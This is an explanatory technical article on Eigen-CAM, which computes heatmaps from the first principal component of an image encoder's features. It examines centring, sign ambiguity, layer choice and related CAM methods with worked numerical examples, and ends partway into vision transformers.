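# Eigen-CAM heatmaps and what they show about pretrained visual encoders

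## Image encoders, feature maps and heatmaps

Eigen-CAM (Bany Muhammad and Yeasin, 2020) draws a heatmap over an image from the numbers that a neural network computes inside its layers. The map is bright where the network's internal response is strong along one dominant direction, and dark elsewhere. CAM stands for "class activation map". The name comes from older methods and fits Eigen-CAM badly, because its computation doesn't involve a class.

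People use Eigen-CAM mainly because it doesn't depend on classes. Many image networks in current use were trained on a large collection of photographs, then released without their final layer for others to build on. Without that layer, a network makes no class prediction for a heatmap to explain. Eigen-CAM still produces a heatmap, which researchers take as a sign of whether the network "focuses on" the objects that matter for their task.

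### From an image to a grid of features

A colour photograph enters a network as three numbers per pixel, for red, green and blue. The encoder, or backbone, is the part of the network that turns those numbers into features, which later layers can use more easily than raw pixels to compute an answer. In a convolutional network, the encoder is a stack of layers that slide small filters across the output of the layer below. Each filter is a block of learned weights. At each position, it multiplies the numbers beneath it by its weights and adds up the results. This produces a grid of numbers that are high where a certain pattern is present and low where it is absent.

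ResNet-50, a fifty-layer network that He, Zhang and colleagues (2015), in *Deep Residual Learning for Image Recognition*, designed at Microsoft Research, is a convenient example because so much later work uses it. It takes a square image of 224×224 pixels. As the image passes through its four main stages, the grid shrinks and the list of numbers at each grid location grows:

| Stage | Grid of locations | Numbers per location | Pixels per grid step |
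|---|---|---|---|
| First | 56×56 | 256 | 4 |
| Second | 28×28 | 512 | 8 |
| Third | 14×14 | 1,024 | 16 |
| Fourth | 7×7 | 2,048 | 32 |

A layer's output, arranged as such a grid, is called a feature map, and each number at a location belongs to a different channel. (Many papers also use "feature map" for the grid of a single channel.) The last feature map of ResNet-50 therefore has 49 locations and 2,048 channels, or 100,352 numbers.

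We can read this block of numbers as 2,048 7×7 pictures, one per channel, or as 49 points in a 2,048-dimensional space, one per location. The older heatmap methods start from the pictures, while Eigen-CAM starts from the points.

A heatmap from this layer is a 7×7 grid, so it contains only 49 values. Neighboring locations are 32 pixels apart in the original image, but the numbers at each location depend on a wider area because the filters of successive layers overlap. Software then stretches the grid to the size of the photograph and smooths the transitions, which can make the heatmap look much more precise than it is.

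### Heads, pretraining and frozen encoders

ResNet-50 averages each channel of its last feature map over the map's 49 locations. This leaves 2,048 numbers for the whole image, which a single linear layer turns into scores for 1,000 classes. That layer is the network's head, the part on top of an encoder that converts its features into a class, an action or a value. ResNet-50's head is small. The network has 25.6 million weights with it and 23.5 million without it, according to *What "Form" of Uncertainty Does Conformal Prediction Quantify?* (2026).

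Most of the training thus goes into the encoder, which needs a lot of data. He and colleagues used 1.28 million labelled photographs from ImageNet, a public collection. The University of Illinois' *Deep Learning Optimization and Computer Vision* slides consider someone who wants to classify flowers or dog breeds but has no huge dataset. Their solution is to keep the ImageNet-trained encoder, replace the 1,000-class layer with a new linear layer, and train that layer for the new task. An encoder whose weights stay fixed during this training is called a frozen encoder.

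Freezing also saves computation. The encoder processes each image once, and all further training uses the stored features. *What "Form" of Uncertainty Does Conformal Prediction Quantify?* relies on this for experiments that refit the model repeatedly, because each refit trains only the head.

A frozen encoder cannot adapt to a new task. If its features carry no information about a small object that the task depends on, no head can detect that object. Someone choosing between pretrained encoders would want to know what their features miss before training anything, and a heatmap looks like an easy way to find out.

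### Heatmaps as weighted sums of channels

The first class activation maps came from Zhou, Khosla and colleagues (2015), in *Learning Deep Features for Discriminative Localization*. Their method applies to networks that end as ResNet-50 does, with an average over locations followed by one linear layer. In such a network the head holds one weight for every pair of channel and class. Write $A^k_{ij}$ for the value of channel $k$ at row $i$ and column $j$ of the grid, and $w^c_k$ for the weight that connects channel $k$ to class $c$. The class activation map is

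$$M^c_{ij} = \sum_k w^c_k A^k_{ij}.$$

The map is the sum of the channels' small pictures, each multiplied by that channel's weight for the class. Zhou and colleagues expect each channel to mark the presence of some visual pattern, so the sum should mark places where patterns that count towards the class occur. The map also has an exact relation to the network's output, which makes its meaning clearer than that of most later heatmaps. Adding up its values over all locations gives the class score, apart from a constant term and division by the number of locations, because the order of summing over channels and locations doesn't matter.

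The heatmap depends on the class. For one photograph of a domed building, the heatmap for "dome" highlighted the round upper part, and the heatmap for "palace" highlighted the flat lower part. Both heatmaps used the same encoder features and differed only in the weights.

The coarseness of the grid also mattered. Zhou and colleagues removed several layers from a network called GoogLeNet, so that its last grid had 14×14 locations instead of 7×7. Its error at locating objects fell from 49.3% to 43.0%, even though its classification error rose from 11.3% to 13.2%. They attribute the original network's worse localisation to its coarser grid. This is plausible, but they had also added a convolutional layer, so the comparison does not isolate the effect of resolution.

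Class activation mapping needs that particular ending of average and linear layer. Selvaraju, Cogswell and colleagues (2016), in *Grad-CAM*, removed the restriction by taking the channel weights from gradients. A gradient here is the answer to a simple question: if this one number in the feature map rose slightly, how fast would the chosen output rise or fall? Let $y^c$ be the score for class $c$ before the network converts scores into probabilities, and let $Z$ be the number of locations. Grad-CAM averages the gradients of each channel over the grid and uses the averages as weights:

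$$\alpha^c_k = \frac{1}{Z}\sum_i\sum_j \frac{\partial y^c}{\partial A^k_{ij}}, \qquad L^c = \mathrm{ReLU}\Big(\sum_k \alpha^c_k A^k\Big).$$

ReLU replaces negative numbers with zero. Selvaraju and colleagues apply it to keep only the regions that raise the score. They found that without it the maps sometimes spread beyond the class in question and located objects less well. If a network already ends in an average and a linear layer, the gradient weights equal the head's weights up to a constant factor. So for the last layer of ResNet-50, the two methods give the same heatmap, apart from the scale and the negative values that ReLU removes.

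Grad-CAM applies more widely because the output $y^c$ can be any differentiable quantity, such as a word in a generated caption or the answer to a question about the image. *Class Activation Mapping in Explainable Computer Vision* (Eshghi, Saadatfar and colleagues, 2026) reviews 57 papers on such methods and gives their common form as a weighted sum of channels, usually with negative values removed at the end. Most of the papers differ in how they estimate the weights, which layer they use, and how they evaluate the result.

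### An encoder with no output to explain

Grad-CAM's formula starts with a class score, $y^c$, which an encoder without its classification head doesn't produce. The encoder outputs 2,048 averaged features, none of which has a name. In *Label-Free Explainability for Unsupervised Models*, Crabbé and van der Schaar (2022) explain that users know what each of a classifier's outputs means but have "no obvious way" to choose which of an encoder's outputs to explain.

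Gradients are still available because every operation in the encoder is differentiable, but the encoder doesn't output a single number to differentiate, so someone has to define one. *Advanced AI explainability for PyTorch*, the PyPI page for a popular library of heatmap methods, uses the term "model target" for a small function that returns one number from the network's output. That number could be the value of a single channel, or the similarity between this image's features and those of another image. Each choice produces a different map, and whoever makes the choice has to be able to justify it.

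Crabbé and van der Schaar propose a general-purpose target. They record the encoder's feature vector for the image, hold it fixed, and measure how well the feature vector of an altered image agrees with it, by multiplying the two vectors entry by entry and adding up the products:

$$g_x(\tilde{x}) = \langle f(x), f(\tilde{x}) \rangle.$$

Here $f$ is the encoder, $x$ is the original image and $\tilde{x}$ is the altered one. Channels with large values in the original get more weight, and channels with a value of zero contribute nothing. When Grad-CAM uses this target, with the averaged features of a ResNet as $f$, each channel's weight is proportional to its average over the image. The heatmap then scores each location by its agreement with the image's average feature vector. Grad-CAM can therefore be used on an encoder without a classification head, but only after choosing what the heatmap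 should explain.

Eigen-CAM avoids the decision by deriving its weights from the feature map alone, without a gradient or a score. Bany Muhammad and Yeasin gave a somewhat different reason for designing it, which was their concern about classifiers that get the answer wrong. In their view, methods that work backwards from the class score assume a correct decision and give a distorted picture when the decision is mistaken. They therefore divided the network into a part that extracts features and a part that classifies, and visualised only the first. This criticism of Grad-CAM is debatable. Someone who wants to know why a network mistook a collie for a dogsled may want exactly the map for "dogsled", and Selvaraju and colleagues count insight into failures among the uses of Grad-CAM. Still, dividing the network this way lets Eigen-CAM work on an encoder that never had a classifier. Li et al.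 (2025), in *DiffCAM*, also build maps without using a model's predictions, by capturing differences between features.

### Principal components in two dimensions

Eigen-CAM extracts the direction of the first principal component of the features, which can be understood with a drawing on paper. Suppose an encoder had two channels and was given a photograph of a football on grass. Two locations on the grass have the features (1, 0) and (0, 1), one at the edge of the ball has (4, 3), and one in the middle of the ball has (8, 6).

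If we plot these as points, with the first channel on the horizontal axis and the second on the vertical, the grass points are close to the origin and the ball points lie further out, along a line that slopes upwards to the right. The first principal component is the direction in which the points extend furthest, here along that line, 0.8 units across for every 0.6 units up.

To score a location, project its point onto the line, that is, compute 0.8 times the first channel plus 0.6 times the second. The grass locations get 0.8 and 0.6, and the ball locations get 5 and 10. Painted back onto the photograph, the four scores make a heatmap with a bright ball on dark grass. Hardly anything has gone missing on the way. The squared lengths of the four points add up to 127, the squares of the four scores to 126, and no other direction would keep more. (These sums measure from the origin. Measuring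 from the centre of the cloud would turn the direction by less than one degree.)

ResNet-50 has 49 points instead of four and 2,048 axes instead of two, so nobody can draw the plot, but the same idea applies. The singular value decomposition, a standard matrix factorisation, finds the direction. Real features will seldom fall so neatly along one line. The calculation uses no information about what a football is. The ball came out bright because its features were large and pointed the same way. If the grass had produced the large numbers instead, it would have come out bright.

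### Three meanings of "attend"

When a heatmap is bright over a ball, people tend to say that the network "attends to" the ball. "Attend" has at least three meanings in this literature, and they are easy to confuse.

Human visual attention, which an eye tracker can measure by recording where a person looks and for how long, has influenced the design of heatmaps. Bany Muhammad and Yeasin compare their method with CNN Fixations, which they describe as inspired by the way human eyes fixate. It traces strong activations from the class score back to the pixels, without using gaze data.

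In a transformer, a type of network that processes an image as a set of patches, "attention" is a technical term. Each layer computes weights that set how much each patch draws on every other patch when the layer updates its features. These weights are real quantities inside the network and can be plotted, but they may not explain its output. Eshghi and colleagues warn that "attention alone is not explanation", partly because information also travels through connections that bypass the attention step.

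"Attend" is also used loosely, to mean that some heatmap is bright over a region. Selvaraju and colleagues write that their map shows "where the model has to look", and Eshghi and colleagues use similar words. A ResNet applies the same filters at every location and does as much arithmetic on an empty sky as on a face, so it does not look anywhere in particular.

Eigen-CAM concerns only this loose sense of "attend". It makes its maps from an encoder's features, so it works on ResNet-50, which has neither a gaze nor attention weights. On a transformer, it also uses the features and ignores the attention weights. When someone reports from an Eigen-CAM map that an encoder attends to the ball, the report literally means that the feature vectors at the ball's locations have large projections onto the first principal component of that one image's features.

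## How Eigen-CAM turns features into a heatmap

Eigen-CAM runs one image through the encoder once (a forward pass) and takes the output of one layer. It then computes the heatmap from that output using only matrix algebra.

### One score per location

The features from a layer whose grid has $H$ rows, $W$ columns and $C$ channels form a matrix $A$, with one row for each of the $N = HW$ locations and one column for each channel. For the last layer of ResNet-50, $A$ has 49 rows and 2,048 columns. Row $i$, written $a_i$, is the feature vector at location $i$. Eigen-CAM doesn't use information about which locations are neighbours, so shuffling the rows before the calculation and restoring their order afterwards would give the same map.

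The singular value decomposition (SVD) factorises the matrix into three parts:

$$A = U\Sigma V^{\top}.$$

The columns of $V$ are directions in channel space, each of length one and all at right angles to one another. Each column of $U$ is the matching pattern over the locations. The diagonal of $\Sigma$ holds the singular values $\sigma_1 \ge \sigma_2 \ge \dots \ge 0$, which measure how strong each direction is in this image. The first column of $V$, written $v_1$, is the unit vector $v$ that makes

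$$\|Av\|^2 = \sum_i (a_i \cdot v)^2$$

as large as possible. Eigen-CAM projects every location onto it:

$$m = A v_1 = \sigma_1 u_1.$$

The result, $m$, has one score per location. Software puts the scores back into the grid, sets negative ones to zero and rescales the rest to run from 0 to 1. It then enlarges the grid to the size of the photograph and overlays it in colour.

Descriptions of Eigen-CAM differ because the map can also be computed without a projection, as the second half of the formula shows. *On the Properties of Feature Attribution for Supervised Contrastive Learning* (2026) uses the first column of $U$ as the map. This version differs from the projection only by the factor $\sigma_1$. Rescaling the scores to the range 0 to 1 removes that factor.

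The score $m_i = \sum_k v_{1k} A_{ik}$ is a weighted sum of channels, like the original class activation map, but with $v_1$ in place of the head's weights for a class. Eigen-CAM computes new weights for each photograph, whereas a class activation map for "dome" uses the same weights on all of them. Bright regions in two Eigen-CAM heatmaps may therefore reflect quite different combinations of channels.

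### The 2020 formula and the library's code

Bany Muhammad and Yeasin write the layer's output as $O = W^{\top} I$, where $I$ is the image and $W$ is the "combined weight matrix" of all layers up to that point. No single matrix $W$ can reproduce a real network on every image, because ReLU sets different numbers to zero between the layers depending on the image.

This does not affect the calculation, because the projection uses only the output $O$, however the network produced it. But the notation can suggest that Eigen-CAM decomposes the network's weights. The paper itself refers once to the principal component of the weight matrix, and Karmani, Sivakaran and colleagues (2024), in *KPCA-CAM*, describe Eigen-CAM as an analysis of weight matrices. The weights are the same for every image, so decomposing them could not produce a heatmap of a particular photograph.

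The paper gives no rule for choosing the sign of $v_1$, although $-v_1$ fits the definition equally well. It also does not mention centring, which means subtracting each channel's average over the image before the SVD. Bany Muhammad and Yeasin refer to the direction of "maximum variation", which suggests the usual, centred kind of principal component analysis (PCA), but their formula applies the SVD to the uncentred output.

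The pytorch-grad-cam library, which the PyPI page describes, settles both questions in code. Hugging Face's *AURA_CXR / pytorch_grad_cam /eigen_cam.py*, a copy of the library's Eigen-CAM class on a site for sharing models and code, is only a few lines long. It turns gradients off and returns whatever a function called `get_2d_projection` computes. AiTLAS, a toolbox for satellite images that adapted the library's code, has that function and the steps around it:

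1. Replace undefined values with zero and reshape the features into locations × channels.
2. Subtract each channel's average over the locations.
3. Compute the SVD and project the centred features onto the first direction.
4. Put the scores back into the grid and set negative ones to zero.
5. Subtract the smallest score, then divide by the largest plus 0.0000001, which prevents division by zero.
6. Enlarge the map to the size of the image, colour it from blue to red and mix it half and half with the photograph.

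The library centres, clips and rescales, but it doesn't check the sign. A comment next to the centring step reads "Centering before the SVD seems to be important here" and adds that the image otherwise comes out negative.

### A grid of nine locations

A simple example is a 3×3 grid with an object in one cell and background in the other eight. The encoder has two channels. Channel 1 responds to the background, with a value of 2 in each background cell and 0 in the object cell. Channel 2 responds to the object, with a value of 4 in the object cell and 0 elsewhere.

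Without centring, $v_1$ is the leading eigenvector of $A^{\top}A$, a table of the channels' squared totals and overlaps. Channel 1 contributes $8 \times 2^2 = 32$ and channel 2 contributes $1 \times 4^2 = 16$. The channels never respond in the same cell, so the overlaps are zero:

$$A^{\top}A = \begin{pmatrix} 32 & 0 \\ 0 & 16 \end{pmatrix}.$$

The first direction is therefore channel 1 alone. The map gives every background cell a score of 2 and the object a score of 0, even though the object has the strongest response in the image.

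If channel 1 responds with 1 instead of 2, its total falls to 8, the first direction switches to channel 2, and the map highlights only the object. The object cell's features are the same as before, so the change in the map comes entirely from the background. Uncentred Eigen-CAM ranks responses by their square multiplied by the area they cover, so a large, faint region can outweigh a small, strong one.

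With channel 1 back at 2, we can centre the features by subtracting the channel averages, 1.78 and 0.44. This leaves (0.22, −0.44) for each background cell and (−1.78, 3.56) for the object. All nine points now lie on one line through the origin, with direction (−0.45, 0.89). Along this direction, the object scores +3.98 and each background cell scores −0.50. After clipping, only the object is bright.

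The SVD could just as well return the opposite direction, (0.45, −0.89). The object would then score −3.98 and the background +0.50. Clipping negative values to zero would remove the object from the heatmap, and rescaling would raise the background from 0.50 to full brightness.

| Version | Background score | Object score | Bright after clipping |
|---|---|---|---|
| Uncentred, channel 1 at 2 | 2 | 0 | Background |
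| Uncentred, channel 1 at 1 | 0 | 4 | Object |
| Centred, channel 1 at 2 | −0.50 | +3.98 | Object |
| Centred, opposite sign | +0.50 | −3.98 | Background |

In this example, the heatmap highlights the object only with centring, and only for one of the two signs the SVD can return. The finished heatmap doesn't show which sign was returned.

### Why centring removes the natural sign

The last layer of ResNet-50 ends in a ReLU, so its features are all zero or positive, which gives an uncentred map a natural sign. Because no feature is negative, replacing the negative entries of any unit vector $v$ with their absolute values can't reduce the size of any location's score, so it can't reduce the sum of squared scores either. There is therefore always a direction with no negative entries that maximises this sum, and every location scores zero or more on it.

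The opposite direction gives scores of zero or less everywhere, so clipping leaves a blank map. An SVD routine may well return that direction, which is probably what the comment about negative images refers to. The blank map is easy to notice, and multiplying the scores by −1 before clipping fixes it.

After the library's centring step, each channel sums to zero over the image, and so do the scores. Any map that isn't blank therefore has both positive and negative locations, and clipping leaves something bright whichever sign is used. A reversed map then looks like an ordinary heatmap of something else, which is harder to notice than the obvious failure that centring removes.

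There is still a good reason to centre. Write $\bar a$ for the average feature vector and $A_c$ for the centred matrix. Then

$$A^{\top}A = A_c^{\top}A_c + N\,\bar a\,\bar a^{\top}.$$

The last term pulls $v_1$ towards the average. In the nine-cell example, the average accounts for 30.2 of the total 48, which is why the background scored highest. When the average dominates, an uncentred map mostly measures how well each location agrees with the image as a whole. Such a map is close to the one Grad-CAM gives with Crabbé and van der Schaar's general-purpose target, and it shows little about what distinguishes one region from the others.

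The map's natural sign also depends on the layer. *SVD-Fusion CAM* (Shahbodaghkhan, Amirmazlaghani and colleagues, 2026) uses EfficientNet, a family of convolutional networks with a smoother activation function than ReLU. It takes the features from before that function, where they can be negative, so even an uncentred map has no guaranteed sign.

### Correcting the sign

Shahbodaghkhan and colleagues examined how often the sign is wrong in a method that applies the SVD to gradients instead of features. One of their variants weights the channels by the first channel direction. They compared the sign that the SVD returned with the direction of the average gradient. The sign was reversed on all their brain scans and on 90.7% of photographs from PASCAL VOC, a collection with boxes drawn around the objects.

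They scored the maps by "lift", the share of a map's brightness that falls on the target divided by the share of the image that the target covers. A uniform map scores 1. Aligning the returned signs raised median lift from 0.02 to 1.87 on the scans and from 0.38 to 1.60 on the photographs. The percentages of reversed signs don't apply to Eigen-CAM, which decomposes a different matrix, but the difference in lift shows how completely a wrong sign can ruin a map.

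Shahbodaghkhan and colleagues also ran Eigen-CAM without sign correction. On the brain scans, its median lift was 0.56, and the middle half of the scores ranged from 0.00 to 2.68. Some of the maps that scored zero may be good maps with the wrong sign, but the experiment didn't include a sign-corrected version of Eigen-CAM to test this.

Chung and Ying (2025), in *Seg-Eigen-CAM*, name the sign ambiguity as a cause of unstable Eigen-CAM maps and propose a correction. Their method explains segmentation networks, which assign a class to every pixel. It works as follows:

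1. Choose a class and a region of the image, and add up the network's scores for that class over the region.
2. Compute the gradient of this sum with respect to every number in the feature map, and take absolute values.
3. Multiply each feature by its absolute gradient.
4. Apply the SVD to the weighted features and project them onto the first direction, as in Eigen-CAM.
5. Compare the largest and smallest scores in the map $L$. Keep the map if the positive extreme is larger in size, and otherwise multiply the whole map by −1.

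As a formula, the last step is

$$L \leftarrow \begin{cases} L & \text{if } |\max L| > |\min L|, \\ -L & \text{otherwise.}\end{cases}$$

A photograph of a person illustrates the correction. Before it, the person had strongly negative scores and parts of the background had weakly positive ones. Afterwards, the person appeared bright. The mixed signs imply that either the software centred the features or the layer contained negative values. The paper's formula does not centre the features, and without centring, non-negative features weighted by absolute gradients could not give scores of mixed signs.

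Their numerical comparison with plain Eigen-CAM is harder to interpret. For a photograph of a dog, they kept only the locations with positive scores, ran the network on what remained, and divided the agreement with the original segmentation by the fraction of the image kept. Their method scored 4.71 and Eigen-CAM 0.23. Keeping only positive scores makes the test extremely sensitive to the sign. The two methods also differ in gradient weighting, so the gap does not measure the effect of the sign correction alone.

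The fifth step needs no gradients, so anyone can add it to Eigen-CAM. It works on the nine-cell grid because the object is small, which makes its score larger in magnitude than the background's (3.98 against 0.50). Suppose a centred image contains just two kinds of location, whose feature vectors are a distance $d$ apart, and one kind covers a fraction $p$ of the grid. That kind scores $d(1-p)$ and the other scores $-dp$, up to a common sign. The score with the larger magnitude therefore always belongs to the kind that covers less than half the grid. If the object filled eight of the nine cells, the fifth step would highlight the background.

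Large objects are common. Among the 1,401 PASCAL VOC photographs that Shahbodaghkhan and colleagues used, 817 had targets covering more than 35% of the image, and those targets covered 64% on average. These figures are based on bounding boxes, which are larger than the objects themselves. Real features vary more than two kinds of location can capture, so the rule may do better than this suggests. Still, Chung and Ying's assumption that the relevant information is on the side with the larger extreme is doubtful for close-up photographs.

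Another option is to take absolute values. A helper function from the same library, in a copy on Hugging Face, does this to the Eigen-CAM projection before making a mask of regions to test. PCG-CAM, a related gradient-based method, takes the absolute value of its final map. Shahbodaghkhan and colleagues report that leaving out this step in tests of PCG-CAM cut its segmentation score from 47.6 to 10.2. Absolute values make the result independent of the sign, but they also brighten regions at both ends of the direction, such as an aeroplane at one end and the sky at the other.

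*PCA- and SVM-Grad-CAM for Convolutional Neural Networks* (2025) uses separate positive and negative maps for each component in networks that contain a PCA layer. Eigen-CAM can also show both signs if we skip the clipping and use one colour for positive values and another for negative values. A reader then sees both regions and can judge which one is the object.

Labelled data can also show what a component's sign means. In *From Local Cues to Global Percepts*, Li, Wen and colleagues (2025) used encoders trained to fill in hidden parts of pictures, and computed a single first component from the features of 1,495 PASCAL VOC images together. The component separated objects from background, and the dataset's object outlines showed which side was which. For one encoder, they report that objects always fell on the negative side, so clipping negative values would have erased every object. Checking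 the labels once settles the sign for all images that share the component, whereas Eigen-CAM computes a new component for each image, so the sign has to be settled each time.

### What the first component leaves out

The singular values show how much of the features the map preserves. The share belonging to the first component is

$$\eta_1 = \frac{\sigma_1^2}{\sum_i \sigma_i^2}.$$

With centred features, this is the share of variance explained; without centring, it is the share of total squared length. In the football example it was 126 out of 127. In the uncentred nine-cell grid it is two thirds whether the map highlights the background (32 of 48) or the object (16 of 24), so the share measures how much one direction captures but can't be used to determine which region is bright.

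The library's function computes all the singular values and then discards them, so a map that preserves 95% of the variance looks the same as one that preserves 20%. Shahbodaghkhan and colleagues found that the first component of their gradient matrices held only 30–35% of the squared length, and the first five together held 63–69%. Features may behave differently, but anyone publishing an Eigen-CAM map could easily print $\eta_1$ beside it.

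A high share can also mislead if the features are uncentred. If we add a third channel to the nine-cell grid with a value of 10 in every cell, the first uncentred component holds 98% of the squared length. This channel contains no information about location. The component's scores are 10.19 for the background and 10.01 for the object, so the map is almost flat. Rescaling subtracts the minimum and stretches the difference of 0.18 over the whole colour scale, which makes the background bright and the object dark. Centring the features removes the constant channel.

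The second component may contain what the first misses. In the uncentred grid with channel 1 set to 2, the second direction is channel 2, and its map shows the object perfectly. Bany Muhammad and Yeasin present maps of the second component for two photographs with several objects as support for other categories. *GFR-CAM* (2025) uses a related procedure to extract a sequence of maps from the last feature map. It also treats the later maps as meaningful explanations, and calls the habit of looking at only one map "tunnel vision".

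The second component requires more careful interpretation than the first. Its direction must be orthogonal to $v_1$, even if the encoder's features for two objects are not orthogonal to each other. Its map must also be orthogonal to the first map, so if the first map is positive everywhere, the second contains both positive and negative values. In that case there is no natural choice of overall sign for the second map, even when the features are non-negative and uncentred.

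A small change in the features can also change which component comes first. In the uncentred grid, the two directions tie when channel 1's response is about 1.41. At 1.40 the map shows the object, and at 1.42 it shows the background. Correcting the sign doesn't help, because the two maps come from different components. Comparing $\sigma_1$ with $\sigma_2$ would show how close an image is to such a tie.

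### Which layer to use

Bany Muhammad and Yeasin use the last convolutional layer. The PyPI page recommends the end of the fourth stage for ResNet-50, and the final feature layer for several other convolutional networks. These layers have the coarsest grid. Shahbodaghkhan and colleagues give a way to work out when that becomes a problem. A target covering a fraction $\rho$ of the image occupies about

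$$n = \rho H W$$

locations. After the usual smooth enlargement, the brightest point of a map lies at the centre of a grid cell. A target narrower than one cell can fall between two centres, and then no choice of channel weights will put the peak inside it. To be safe at any position, the target has to span two cells in each direction, or four cells in total.

In the last grid of ResNet-50, from the fourth stage, four cells cover 8% of the image, or a square of 64×64 pixels in a 224×224 photograph. An object covering 1% of the image occupies half a cell in the fourth stage, two in the third and about eight in the second. The experiments with SVD-Fusion CAM agree with the rule of thumb, since adding a finer layer stopped being useful once an object covered somewhere between 3.3 and 4.5 cells. The rule describes only what a grid can resolve. Two types of brain tumour occupied 2.5 and 3.0 cells,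 but their median lift differed by more than a factor of two.

An earlier layer gives a sharper map, but it shows different features from a later layer's map. Bany Muhammad and Yeasin note that early layers respond to edges and corners, and that only later layers respond to anything like a category. Grad-CAM can use gradients to pick out the early channels that affect a class. Eigen-CAM instead follows the strongest variation shared across channels, which in an early layer may be the texture of a lawn.

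The library also accepts a list of layers and averages their maps, which the PyPI page suggests for users who aren't sure which layer will perform best. However, the software clips and rescales each layer's map before averaging, so a map with the wrong sign counts as much as a correct one. If one layer highlights only the object and another only the background, the average is 0.5 everywhere and the object can't be distinguished. Averaging can also blur correct maps. Shahbodaghkhan and colleagues tested averaging with SVD-Grad-CAM but not with Eigen-CAM; both methods give each channel a single weight for the whole image. Averaging two layers reduced SVD-Grad-CAM's median lift from 1.63 to 1.47 on brain scans and from 1.54 to 1.46 on photographs.

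### A bright spot in almost every image

The software rescales each map by its own maximum. The scores of a centred map add up to zero, so at least one is positive unless all are zero, and rescaling gives the highest positive score a brightness of almost exactly 1. The map is blank only when the image's features are identical at every location.

Multiplying all the features in the nine-cell grid by 0.001 lowers the object's score from 3.98 to 0.00398. That is still tens of thousands of times larger than the small constant in the division, so the finished heatmap looks the same. A photograph of a bare wall will also get a red spot, wherever the encoder's features deviate most in the direction that clipping kept. The spot marks the highest score in that image, which isn't evidence that the encoder responded strongly or found an object.

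The blue areas are just as easy to misread. In a centred map, zero is the image's average score, so clipping negative scores to zero gives the same blue to a location slightly below average and to one far below it.

Thresholds set relative to a map's own maximum have the same problem. To locate objects, Bany Muhammad and Yeasin scaled each map to run from 0 to 255, kept everything above 5–15% of the maximum, depending on the network, and drew a box around the largest remaining segment. The localisation results in their 2020 paper are based on these boxes. A photograph without any object would normally produce a box too.

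Keeping the raw scores and using one colour scale for images from the same encoder and layer would show which responses are weak. Each image's scores would still come from its own direction $v_1$, unless one computes a shared direction, as Li and colleagues did. Raw scores from different encoders have no common unit.

### Relatives that decompose something else

Several methods have similar names and produce similar pictures, but are easiest to tell apart by what they decompose. In the table, $G$ is the gradients of a chosen output with respect to the features, and $\odot$ is entry-by-entry multiplication.

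| Method | What it decomposes | Needs an output to explain |
|---|---|---|
| Eigen-CAM | Features $A$ | No |
| Eigen-Grad-CAM | Gradients times features, $G \odot A$ | Yes |
| Seg-Eigen-CAM | Absolute gradients times features, $\lvert G\rvert \odot A$ | Yes |
| SVD-Fusion CAM | Gradients $G$ | Yes |
| KPCA-CAM | Similarities between pairs of locations | No |
| Deep feature factorisation | Features $A$, into non-negative parts | No |

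Eigen-Grad-CAM, which the PyPI page describes as looking like Grad-CAM "but cleaner", makes the map depend on a class but still has Eigen-CAM's sign problem. In the last layer of ResNet-50, the gradient of a class score is the same at every location of a channel, because the network averages over the locations next. Multiplying by the gradients before the SVD therefore only scales each channel by a constant, which can be negative. The library's `eigen_smooth` option for Grad-CAM projects the weighted channels in the same way, so it has the same sign problem and should give an identical map for this layer.

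The abstract of the 2021 journal version by Bany Muhammad and Yeasin calls plain Eigen-CAM "class discriminative", while the PyPI page lists it with "no class discrimination". The PyPI page is right if the term means what it does for Grad-CAM.

KPCA-CAM replaces ordinary PCA with kernel PCA, which can follow curved patterns in the features. Karmani and colleagues build a matrix $K$ whose entry $K_{ij}$ measures the similarity between the feature vectors $a_i$ and $a_j$ at locations $i$ and $j$. The heatmap is $L = K V_1$, where $V_1$ is the first eigenvector of $K$. If similarity is the dot product $a_i \cdot a_j$, $L$ is the uncentred Eigen-CAM map up to scale. They use two other similarity measures, $\tanh(\gamma\, a_i \cdot a_j + r)$ and $\exp(-\gamma \|a_i - a_j\|^2)$.

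Eigen-CAM takes a linear combination of features that the encoder's non-linear steps have already shaped. This weakens the objection that the method is linear while convolutional networks are non-linear. However, a linear projection can miss a group of locations that doesn't lie along a straight line in channel space.

The exponential similarity depends only on the distance between two feature vectors, so the strength of a response has no effect by itself. Applied as written to the nine-cell grid, it makes the background brighter than the object for every positive $\gamma$, because the eight background cells resemble one another. Lowering channel 1 from 2 to 1 made uncentred Eigen-CAM switch to the object, but it doesn't change the result here.

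Deep feature factorisation approximates $A$ as a sum of several parts, each consisting of a non-negative pattern over locations and a non-negative combination of channels. On the nine-cell grid, two parts reproduce the features exactly, one for the background and one for the object. Because the patterns are non-negative, their signs can't be flipped, and the parts don't have to be orthogonal. But the user has to choose the number of parts in advance and then decide which one shows the object.

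### Run time

Piland, Sweet and Czajka (2025), in *DiffGradCAM*, found that Eigen-CAM was slower than Grad-CAM, even though it needs no gradients. They timed 110 maps per method on a single NVIDIA RTX A6000 graphics card and discarded the first ten. Eigen-CAM took 78.6 milliseconds per map and Grad-CAM took 52.0. Score-CAM, which runs the network again for each channel, took 1,160.

The SVD need not take much computation. A reduced SVD of a 49×2,048 matrix takes on the order of five million multiplications, compared with roughly four billion for a forward pass through ResNet-50. Shahbodaghkhan and colleagues use a reduced SVD on their gradient matrices and report a total overhead of only 3% over Grad-CAM. The AiTLAS code instead computes the full factorisation, which includes a 2,048×2,048 matrix of directions, but uses only one row of that matrix. If Piland and colleagues timed similar code,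 the full factorisation may account for much of the extra 27 milliseconds.

The library's `aug_smooth` option averages the maps of six versions of the image, made by flipping it and changing its brightness, and takes about six times as long as computing a single map. Eigen-CAM computes a separate SVD for each version, and each SVD has its own arbitrary sign.

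## Eigen-CAM on vision transformers

Bany Muhammad and Yeasin defined Eigen-CAM for convolutional layers. Many of the encoders people now download are vision transformers, which represent an image as a list of feature vectors instead of a grid of channels. The calculation needs little change because it only requires a table with one row per image location. The heatmap is harder to interpret, though, because a transformer's feature vectors are less closely tied to their locations than a convolutional network's.

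### Patches, tokens and the class token

A vision transformer cuts the image into non-overlapping square patches. It puts each patch's pixel values in a single list, multiplies the list by a learned matrix, and adds a code for the patch's position. The result is a token, the patch's feature vector, which the network updates from layer to layer.

Most vision transformers add a class token that doesn't correspond to any patch. It starts with the same value for every image and picks up information from the patches as it passes through the network. In a standard classifier, the head uses only this token.

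The network is a stack of blocks. Each block first runs attention, which gives every token a weighted mix of information from all the tokens, and then passes each token separately through a small network. The block adds each step's result to the existing token. The number of tokens stays the same throughout, so the grid of patches doesn't shrink as ResNet-50's does.

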